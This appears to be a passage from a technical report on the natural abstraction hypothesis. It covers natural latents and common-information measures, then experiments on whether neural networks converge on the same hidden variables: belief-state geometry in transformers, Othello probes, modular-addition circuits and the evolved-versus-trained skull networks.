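Information theorists defined exact versions of these two sizes in the 1970s, as *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains. Gács and Körner's common information is the entropy of the largest variable that two observers can each compute with certainty from their own data. The algorithm is easy for a small known distribution. It draws a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and links an X dot to a Y dot if those values can occur together. Each connected group of dots is one value of the latent.

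Wyner's common information is the smallest number of bits that a latent must carry about the observables to bring the mediation error to zero. Mutual information always lies between Gács and Körner's measure and Wyner's, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, mutual information is 0.53 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits. Gács and Körner's measure is zero because every pair of values can occur, which links all the values into one group. Even very rare errors do this, so the measure is of little use on noisy data unless it is relaxed. Machine-learning researchers have used the idea to train networks that separate what two sensory inputs share from what is unique to each.

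A reader of the same post pointed out that Correlation Explanation (CorEx), by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, searches for latents with low mediation error. The user limits the number of latents, and CorEx looks for those that leave the least dependence unexplained. Some versions find latents one at a time, each explaining dependence that the earlier ones did not.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on personality tests, DNA and text. CorEx grouped the questions in a personality survey by the five traits the survey was designed to measure. A later version for Gaussian data handled brain scans with more than 100,000 measured points.

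The survey result is weaker support for human-compatibility than it appears, because psychologists select such questions partly for correlated answers about the same trait, so CorEx recovered a structure that people had built into the survey. The DNA and brain scans are better data for testing natural latents, since nobody designed their correlations. By the formula above, a small latent that explains a lot of dependence must consist mostly of shared information, so CorEx's latents may well be redundant. An experimenter could check this by computing how well each observable predicts the latents.

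Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a more recent theory of concepts. Roughly, it is about how to divide a description of many variables among several latents so that someone interested in only a few of the variables needs to read only a few of the latents. It could be used to score candidate sets of concepts, but it does not yet seem to have led to a program for finding them.

### Gaussian latents and distance

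*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that two correlated Gaussian measurements have no exact natural latent unless they are identical. If each measurement determined the latent, some function of the first would always equal some function of the second. But a function of one measurement can't correlate more strongly with a function of the other than the measurements correlate with each other, so the latent can only be a constant.

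Approximate latents exist, but at a cost. If the measurements have correlation ρ and the latent leaves as much dependence unexplained as a correlation of s would create, its weaker redundancy error averages at least

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + s))

bits per measurement. At ρ = 0.8 the measurements share 0.74 bits, and a latent that explains all of it has a redundancy error of at least 0.42. Leaving just 0.05 bits unexplained lowers that to 0.26. At ρ = 0.5 a full explanation costs 0.29 bits per measurement, more than the 0.21 bits they share. A random search over other latents found none that beat the limit.

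Canonical correlation analysis, a standard technique, converts two sets of Gaussian measurements into independent pairs, each with its own correlation. Wentworth's 2021 calculation would have done the same if he had rescaled his variables. *Introduction* previews, without a proof, the result that the best latent reduces every strongly correlated pair to the same leftover correlation, the "waterline", and does not affect pairs that start below it.

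This explains why a shared latent should lose its components one at a time as the observers move apart. The table shows the effect calculated for three pairs whose correlations fall with distance, with up to 0.5 bits of mediation error allowed.

| Distance | Correlations of the three pairs | Waterline | Bits the latent carries about each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.51 | 1.31, 0.19, 0 |
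| Further | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.51, 0, 0 |
| Furthest | 0.6, 0.2, 0.02 | None | 0, 0, 0 |

The number of components jumps, but the latent's information about a pair shrinks smoothly to zero as the pair's correlation approaches the waterline, so the *Introduction* is only partly right to describe these changes as abrupt. Weak components would fade before strong ones in almost any linear system, so seeing that order would prove little. The distinctive prediction is that the latent contains no information about some pairs that are still measurably correlated.

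The result also depends on how the experimenter sets the allowed error. In the last row the observers share only 0.35 bits, less than the 0.5 allowed, so a constant is good enough. If the allowed error were a fraction of the shared information, the strongest pair would never drop out. There is no particular reason to expect trained networks to minimise these errors, so failing to find the pattern in such networks could just mean that training doesn't produce optimal latents.

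### Can the observables always determine the latent?

Some latents include randomness of their own, so the observables can't determine them. Wentworth and Lorell offered their prize for settling whether a latent without such randomness can always do nearly as well. A reply to *$500 Bounty Problem* explains why this seems plausible. If the observables determine the first binary digit of a latent and the later digits are mostly noise, one can keep the first digit and discard the rest.

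Wentworth and Lorell's August 2025 proof changed the latent in several steps, each of which was supposed to multiply the error by at most a small factor. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed to justify one of these steps, which redrew the latent from a single observable. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found that this step was wrong. With Lorell's help, they then found cases where it increased the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof, and for a time thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

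Wentworth and Lorell then attempted several repairs. They conjectured that if a distribution nearly fits two patterns of independence, forcing it into one and then the other adds only a limited error. Lorell refuted the general conjecture by computer, but the two later proved it for the redundancy conditions. Lorell also proved that the faulty step works if errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The original claim about KL divergence remained open.

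Harwood and Gillen searched for counterexamples to the whole conjecture. They started with two fair bits and varied how often the bits agree. For each setting, they computed the lowest total error for a latent that may include randomness and for one that may not. The lowest error without randomness was never more than 1.82 times the lowest error with randomness allowed.

The worst case occurs when the bits agree 89% of the time. Two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant leaves I(X;Y) unexplained, and a copy of X has a redundancy error of H(X|Y). At 89% agreement, both errors are half a bit, while the best random latent has a total error of about 0.275 bits. The two simple latents can't settle the conjecture in general. For two of the six-bit strings, both latents have an error of three bits, even though the shared bits form an exact natural latent.

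Harwood and Gillen also searched distributions in which each observable has three possible values. After tens of hours of automated searching, the worst ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but only because the program had failed to find the best latent. They took this as moderately strong evidence that the conjecture was true.

In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux* (2026) announced a proof of the conjecture, showing that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Lorell had spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is so tangled that he declined to present it in prose. One reader had independently written the conjecture in Lean without AI and confirmed that the proof covers that version too. Within weeks, others reduced the factor to 96.

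Another reader reported a lower bound of 1.948, so the searches over tiny distributions had missed worse cases, and the true factor must be higher than they suggested.

A stricter version of the conjecture, which allows no increase in mediation error and limits only the growth in redundancy error, is false. In the counterexample, X is a fair bit, and a copy of it is wrong 10% of the time. The latent equals X 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. It has slightly less mediation error than a constant and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent with mediation error at least as low has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, about 100 times as large, and making the original latent blank more often raises this ratio without limit. The AI model Claude Opus 5 produced the counterexample, which a reader posted in the discussion of *Redux*.

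A factor of 96 is too large to help with most real data. For two Gaussian measurements with correlation 0.99, the three errors of the best latent add up to about 0.62 bits, so a factor of 96 allows an error of 59 bits. The measurements share only 2.8 bits, so even a constant latent would have a smaller error than that. A factor of two would allow only 1.2 bits, and a search limited to deterministic latents could then be relied on to find a useful one.

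## Do trained models recover the structure built into a simulated world?

Neural networks trained to predict the output of a simulated world often encode the variables that generated it, in a form that a simple probe can read almost perfectly. It is much less clear that the networks use those variables for anything beyond their training task.

The experiments follow the design Wentworth proposed for testing convergence. The network trains only on the simulation's output, without access to the hidden variables. The experimenter, who built those variables into the simulation, can then compare them with what the network learned.

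### Keeping track of a hidden state

The most exact tests use hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know which of the three steps comes next. Their belief state is the probability they assign to each hidden state, given the symbols they have seen so far.

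If η is the current list of probabilities and the symbol x arrives, the new belief state is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. Because **1** is a column of ones, the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

| Symbols seen | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is random | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
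|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows give the same odds for the next symbol but very different odds for the one after. A network that kept only its forecast of the next symbol would lose that difference and predict worse one step later.

The belief state is a complete summary in the sense used earlier, because once you know it, the past adds no information about the future. It covers the next symbol as well as distant ones, so it contains more than information at a distance. Many machines can generate the same symbols, but Shai and colleagues argue that the smallest one gives a canonical set of beliefs, so the choice of which beliefs to look for isn't arbitrary. An ideal predictor must have this information somewhere, but it need not store it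 in a form that people can read.

### A fractal inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of symbols generated by processes with hidden states. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs reached by all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

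The network's last layer represents each sequence with 64 numbers. The team used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that best matched the correct beliefs, and the resulting plot reproduced the fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any 64 numbers. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

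Mess3 has a weakness as a test because the odds of the next symbol are enough to work out the belief. The team therefore tried a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs inside the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Distances between next-symbol forecasts gave only 0.31.

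This second geometry appeared only when the team combined all the layers. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee a linear representation, though training tends to produce one.

### Do other architectures agree?

Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry a running memory, whereas transformers look back at all the earlier symbols at once. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained both types on Mess3 and two other processes. No machine with finitely many hidden states can generate either of the other two, but a few numbers are enough to predict them. For one of these two processes, those numbers follow the mathematics of a single quantum bit, although the networks ran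 on ordinary computers.

In the transformers and the LSTM, a recurrent design, the angles between beliefs matched the theory with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. An alternative description based on only the last three symbols had an R² of 0.36 to 0.88. Riechers and colleagues report the same geometry in two other recurrent designs, but not in untrained networks.

This is good evidence for convergence across designs, especially since the theory specified the shared summary in advance. But all the networks had the same data and goal, and they came close to the best possible predictions. The experiment doesn't show what learners with different goals or sensors would do.

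The agreement also doesn't extend to every layer. Exact updating is sequential, because what one symbol reveals depends on the symbols before it. A transformer's attention mechanism instead adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In one Mess3 process, a symbol's influence fell by 45% with each further step into the past. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that this produces a different fractal halfway through a one-layer transformer, and they derived its shape from the limits of attention. The next part of the network then turned this fractal into the correct beliefs. Someone who compared two network designs only at their middle stages could therefore conclude that they disagreed, even if both went on to reach the correct beliefs.

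### Dividing a world into parts

The theorems about redundant information don't specify how it divides into separate variables. *Transformers learn factored representations*, by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), tests whether training determines the division. The team ran five independent processes at once and merged their outputs into a single symbol, one of 432, with no explicit indication that there were five parts.

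A belief about each of the five processes has three entries, so a joint description has 3⁵ = 243 entries, or 242 free numbers because the entries add up to one. Five separate descriptions need only two free numbers each, or ten in total. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the network's activity fell to about ten, whereas the joint description would have needed 135. The five parts occupied directions at right angles to each other. Larger networks, with room for all 242 numbers, gave similar results.

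The team then made the processes depend on each other in ways that separate descriptions can't capture. The networks still learned the separate descriptions first and added the missing dimensions only later, although this made their early predictions worse. If training favours separate parts, different networks are more likely to settle on the same discrete variables, which would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. But training might then also produce separate variables when the world has no separate parts, so finding them in a network doesn't prove that they exist in the world.

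In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. A transformer trained on the exchange kept a separate belief about each agent, and linear probes recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. The paper also proves that any two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in feedback, so we can infer little about the world from the existence of such a description. The description is useful when it takes fewer dimensions. Merging some of the symbols can eliminate this reduction, which is a concern for learners outside the laboratory because their sensors nearly always blur what they observe.

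### Larger models and messier text

All of these networks were small and trained only on the simulated world. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used six openly available language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. Without training the models further, they gave each one 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov process, and repeated this for 40 processes. The model had to work out from the letters both how the process behaved and which state it was in.

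Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. These figures overstate how well the models did, because for three of the four families of processes, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. The difference between the two sets of scores is more informative, and it was larger for the processes where, in theory, it should be. The models' predictions were also less impressive than the probe results. The model that the paper examines most closely was typically about as accurate as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

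*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. Jerpelea arranged these directions in a ring, and about every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new, smaller network on the text alone.

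A probe recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. It picked the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated. The R² was 0.41 for a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere instead of only to a neighbour. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions rather than the order in which they follow each other.

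With natural-looking text, the network's arrangement of the eight states weakly reflected the ring. Jerpelea averaged the network's activity for each state, using only the text before the first switch, because traces of the previous state would otherwise produce a ring on their own. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted these averages best, and it did not stand out in the control network. But the ring accounted for only 38% of the differences between the averages.

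### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe can calculate a variable from a network's activity even if the network itself never does. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when probes can read several candidate variables, they can't show which of them the network relies on. In Mess3, for example, a network that stored only its next-symbol forecast would pass the probe for beliefs as well as one that stored the beliefs.

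Interventions test whether the network uses the variable that the probe found. The experimenter takes the part of the network's activity that the probe identified and replaces its values with those it would have after a different sequence. The output should change to match the new values if the network uses the variable, and stay roughly the same if the variable is merely a by-product.

The board game Othello provided an early example, described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024). In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of moves, without ever showing it a board. Nonlinear probes could still identify from its activity which squares each side held, but probes that powerful might be working out the board state themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe works too, because the network represents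 discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than as black or white. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed accordingly. The network had recovered the structure of the board, though in different coordinates from those the experimenters first looked for.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven language models and found that their board features were highly similar once mapped into a common space. However, all seven models learned the same game, and a flexible enough mapping can make representations look more alike than they are.

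Interventions on belief states have mostly worked as well. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the network's belief about one agent, its forecast moved about 98% of the way to the correct forecast for the new belief. Some other processes resisted this kind of steering, which the probes alone would not have revealed.

Balcells and colleagues edited their language models' beliefs at the last ten symbols, and the forecasts shifted towards the inserted belief. Inserting a random belief didn't produce the same shift. But every belief includes a forecast of the next symbol, and that part alone could have caused the change. The team could also manipulate the rest of the belief, but they could not establish whether it affects later predictions. The rest distinguishes a belief state from a next-symbol forecast, so the causal evidence is still incomplete on the point that matters most for the hypothesis.

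### Predicting orbits without Newton's forces

Even a successful intervention tests a network only on the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues test whether networks carry the built-in structure over to new tasks. They retrain a network many times on small invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, and study how it extrapolates. In the simplest case, they assign each state a 0 or a 1 at random. A network that relies on the state should give the same answer to two inputs that share a state, whichever dataset it has just learned. Across many datasets, it should often give different answers to inputs with different states. The second condition is needed because a network that always answers 0 would satisfy the first.

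In their main test, they trained a transformer on the positions of planets and suns in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not encountered. When they retrained it on a small sample of the gravitational forces on the planets, it predicted forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas found that these predictions followed a law nothing like Newton's, and the law changed with the sample of data. In Othello, networks extrapolated according to which moves were legal rather than the full board. So a network may contain a representation of the board that people can read and even edit, but not use it when learning something new.

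The orbit result is weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis than it first appears. The paper notes that Kepler's geometric patterns predicted orbits very precisely without explaining why the planets follow them. The network was likewise trained only to predict positions, whereas Wentworth's claim is about learners under pressure to be generally capable. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, so tracking it would have done little to improve the network's predictions. The hypothesis also doesn't single out force, which changes throughout an elliptical orbit. Energy and angular momentum are more obvious candidates for information at a distance because they stay constant.

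The choice of force can't explain everything, however, because the network also showed little tendency to extrapolate from the full Newtonian state (relative positions, velocities and masses), which determines the energy and angular momentum. The experiment is strong evidence that accurate prediction of one kind of data isn't enough to make a network use the physicists' variables. Testing the hypothesis itself would require training networks on many tasks that depend on those variables and seeing whether the failure persists. There is some reason to expect improvement, since the models that did better on this test also did better when retrained for new tasks that depend on the underlying state.

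Vafa and other colleagues had found a similar gap in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always produced valid routes, but the street map implied by their outputs contained impossible streets, and they failed much more often when forced to take detours. This is probably because a wrong street barely raises the training loss if few training routes would expose the error. By contrast, in a hidden Markov process with three states, practically every sequence exposes a wrong belief about the hidden state.

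### Rules or matching statistics?

A network can also do well in a rule-governed world by learning patterns that usually accompany the rule, rather than the rule itself. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) designed a game to distinguish the two. Players uncover tiles on a 7 × 7 grid and try to find all the red ones while revealing as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a pyramid or a symmetric pattern.

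For each rule, the team also made "task metamers", boards with similar statistics that don't come from the rule. They trained a network to guess a hidden tile from all the others, started with a random board, and used the network to redraw every tile 20 times. With two exceptions, the metamers did not differ significantly from the originals in their share of red tiles or in how often neighbouring pairs and triples matched.

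The 800 human participants did better on the boards made by rules, while the recurrent networks and three other designs, including a transformer, did better on the metamers. However, the recurrent networks did better on rectangles and crosses when the boards followed the rule, and people did about equally well on both kinds of board for symmetry.

The result suggests that humans and networks learned different structure from the same small world, which would count against convergence. But part of the networks' advantage may come from how the team made the metamers. If the tile-guessing network had learned the rule perfectly, its redrawn boards should have followed the rule too. The metamers therefore differ from the originals in whatever that network failed to learn, and other networks may well have trouble learning the same things.

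The people and the networks also had very different experience. People had seen rectangles and pyramids all their lives but had no training on the boards, whereas each network had played millions of games with one kind of board and had no other training. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on much larger datasets might give even a simple network the human advantage. An experimenter could test this by first training networks on a wide range of pictures and then having them play with both kinds of board.

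## When several solutions work equally well, do networks choose the same one?

When a task has several equally good solutions, separately trained networks often use the same general method but carry it out with different variables. The clearest evidence comes from small algebra problems, because researchers can list many of the possible solutions in advance.

Tasks with several perfect solutions test convergence more sharply than the hidden Markov processes do, because accuracy can't explain why networks would learn the same solution. Predicting a hidden Markov process as well as possible requires the information in the belief state, so that task itself forces much of the agreement between networks.

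### Combining rearrangements

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as doing one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two elements of a group and output the result of combining them.

One solution replaces each rearrangement with a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Mathematicians call the set of matrices a representation, but this report calls it a "matrix code" to avoid confusion with a network's own representations. The simplest useful code assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. It is easy to learn but only halves the number of possible answers. Five larger codes, with 4 × 4, 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 matrices, each assign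 a different matrix to each of the 120 rearrangements.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. In the network they examined most closely, two codes explained about 85% of the variation in the output scores, and deleting the rest did not worsen its performance. Of its 128 hidden units, 7 were used for the +1/−1 code, 119 were used for a 4 × 4 code called "standard", and 2 were never active.

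The choice of codes varied across 50 runs with different random seeds. Networks most often used two codes, typically the same two as above, but some used more. The other 4 × 4 code and the two 5 × 5 codes were less common, and the 6 × 6 code never appeared. *Natural Abstractions* notes that networks learned different codes in different orders even with the same design and order of training data. They also used the standard code more often than the other 4 × 4 code, even though the latter performs better for weights of the same overall size, so they weren't simply finding the most efficient solution.

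Chughtai and colleagues treat this as evidence for "weak universality" (shared principles) and against "strong universality" (the same features in every network). The result fits Wentworth's hypothesis better than that suggests, because he expects narrow learners to use different subsets of one discrete set. But the discreteness comes partly from the mathematics, since any numbers attached to the 120 rearrangements can be split into parts that belong to the different codes, much as any sound can be split into pure tones. The experiment also shows that each network relies on only a few of the codes and keeps them in separate units.

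Researchers have also disputed the shared method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under identical conditions and found that they sort rearrangements into subsets called cosets instead of multiplying matrices. Disagreement over what a single network computes makes it hard to tell whether two networks compute the same thing.

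### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add this way on a clock with 59 hours. They described two procedures that both start by placing the numbers around a circle. The "Clock" procedure adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The "Pizza" procedure averages the two points and then needs only absolute values, which are easy for a network's simpler layers to compute.

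On a 12-hour clock, with 30° per hour, the Pizza procedure can add 1 and 3 like this:

1. Place 1 at 30° and 3 at 90°. Their coordinates are (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1).
2. Average them. The midpoint is (0.43, 0.75), in the direction 60°.
3. Double the direction, using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The new first coordinate is |0.43| − |0.75| = −0.32. Doing the same with the axes turned by 45° gives a second coordinate of 0.61. The point (−0.32, 0.61) lies at about 117°.
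4. Choose the nearest hour, which is 4, at 120°.

The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on one line through the centre, but at different distances from it.

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 60° | 0.87 | 120° |
| 6 and 10 | 240° | 0.50 | 480°, the same as 120° |
| 5 and 11 | None | 0 | None |

The last pair shows the procedure's weakness, which is that numbers on opposite sides of the clock always have their midpoint at the centre, whatever their sum. The trained networks used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle was closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, it answered 32.8% of the problems correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained about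 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

The experimenters could switch between the procedures by changing the strength of the network's attention mechanism. Weak attention led to Pizza and strong attention to Clock, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed stronger attention to use Clock.

Many networks used neither procedure. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including theirs. That seems too strong, given how many of Zhong and colleagues' networks failed the criterion.

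### Do the two procedures reduce to one?

McCracken and colleagues argue that networks trained on modular addition all follow an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer fits every circle. Under this theory, the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the clock's size, and in the trained networks it did.

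But this scheme does not specify which circles a network uses or how it computes with them. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Networks that follow the same scheme do have something in common, but less than if they also used the same variables.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the units that respond to the same circle and studied each group's inputs in the first layer after attention. In a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in these inputs, which formed the same filled disc in both networks. Adding the two points produces exactly this shape, so the Clock network also seems to start by adding them, as the Pizza network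 does. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern.

A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions:

(cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b)

Here a and b are the angles of the two numbers. Adding the first entry to the third and the second to the fourth flattens the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks may always learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it.

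Their evidence makes Clock and Pizza look much more similar, but the networks' outputs still differed. Zhong and colleagues' scale measures, from 0 to 1, how little a network's output scores depend on the gap between its two inputs. The Pizza network was at 0.17 and the Clock network at 0.85, so the Pizza network's outputs depended much more on the gap. The new analysis also doesn't explain the networks that used lines and curves. Counting a flattened shape as a match is a lenient standard, because any representation is a flattened version of some larger one.

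When the number of hours is prime, the remaining variation in which circles networks choose is hardly evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Multiplying every number on a 59-hour clock by 2 changes one circle into another and leaves the rules of addition intact, so both circles suit the task equally well. On a 66-hour clock the circles are not all equivalent, and McCracken and colleagues found that every network design favoured those that match the divisors of 66. The matrix codes for rearrangements aren't interchangeable either, because they come in different sizes, so variation in which codes networks learn is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than variation in circles.

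### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. The team could also draw each internal unit's activity as a picture.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users looked at 15 images at a time and picked the parents of the next generation. To make the second, the team gave the first network's layout random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method.

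The evolved network represents the skull's left–right symmetry in its early layers and has separate units for the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network contains irregular patterns that become symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it distorted the picture. The trained network might have been just as orderly in other coordinates, so the team also changed many weights at once in random directions. The difference remained, and two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

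This is a clear example of identical behaviour with different internal variables, but the two networks were produced in very different ways. People chose the evolved network's ancestors, so its recognisable parts may partly reflect those people's taste. The trained network learned to reproduce every pixel of one fixed picture, which didn't require it to represent the similarity between the left and right sides.

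### Changing goals and structured data

Picbreeder users also changed their goals as they went. If a mutated egg looked like a teapot, they could start breeding teapots. In a 2005 simulation, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested the effect of changing goals by evolving small circuits of logic gates. In one example, both goals depended on whether inputs 1 and 2 differed and whether inputs 3 and 4 differed. One goal required both differences, and the other required at least one. Circuits that evolved under one fixed goal were usually tangled, but those that evolved while the goal switched every 20 generations developed a separate module for each comparison.

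The goals shared these parts because Kashtan and Alon designed them that way. The result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the goals learners face in the real world also share parts, and those parts come from the structure of the world.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how goals and data combine in a simple case. Suppose a network sees squares and circles that are either red or blue. Subtracting its average activity for red circles from that for red squares gives a "shape" direction, and the blue objects give another. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if shape has the same direction for both colours and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. For a linear network at the end of training,

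α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

The quantity νₓ compares how strongly the inputs vary with particular combinations of shape and colour to how strongly they vary with shape alone. The quantity ν_y makes the same comparison for the targets, the answers the network learns to give. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, α is one third. If the targets represent shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, even when νₓ is large.

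The formula is symmetric, so inputs with a νₓ of 0 also give an α of 1, for any targets that depend on shape at all. This case matters most for the hypothesis because the data alone determine the result, even when goals differ. The pixel game with two goals is at the other extreme because its random board has no structure for the players to share.

Yang and colleagues also found that deeper networks reach higher scores. The size of the starting weights affects the highest score reached during training, but not the final one. In networks with ReLU units, a common type of non-linear unit, the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

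These results rest on simplifying assumptions, including symmetric data and an output layer that always fits perfectly. In practice, the score levelled off well below 1 for an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on simple 3D shapes. The score compares directions within one network, so two networks could both score 1 for shape and still differ in which other concepts they represent.

### Would more capable learners agree?

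Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that nothing in these networks' training required them to become generally capable. That is a fair reading of Wentworth's capability condition, though his working description of the learners seems broad enough to include these networks. Clock arithmetic is also a poor model of information at a distance, because its two inputs are independent.

A larger network is not enough to meet the condition. Zhong and colleagues' deeper transformers used circles less often than their one-layer ones, but they still had only one task. Kumar, Clune and colleagues give an example from a more general learner, the language model GPT-3. In three trials each, it always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. Six trials are very few,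 and they acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, although those models might still use different mechanisms.

A direct test could use the 120 rearrangements. An experimenter would train some networks only to combine two rearrangements, and others also to reverse one, combine three, or decide whether two sequences of moves have the same result. Any of the five larger matrix codes is enough for all these tasks, so the tasks don't require a particular one. The experimenter would train many networks of each kind, using several designs, and measure how many examples each network needs to learn a new task. A control group would be trained on the same number of tasks, but with the rearrangements relabelled at random for each task so that the tasks share no usable structure.

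If the reply is right, the networks with more related tasks should learn the new task faster and use the same code more often, while the control group should show neither effect. If the networks with more related tasks learn faster but their codes vary as much as before, greater generality has not produced convergence, at least in this small setting. A similar experiment could train networks to draw thousands of different skulls, then examine those that can also draw new ones. If their internal patterns were still fractured, a lack of pressure to generalise could no longer explain the fracturing.

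## Do models become more alike as they improve?

More capable vision and language models tend to agree more about which things are alike, but the agreement is low and mostly concerns broad categories. Researchers dispute whether anything beyond this is converging. These comparisons are less controlled than those on the algebra problems, because large models differ in many ways at once. But they include models trained on different kinds of input, and Wentworth expects those to converge too if they are capable enough.

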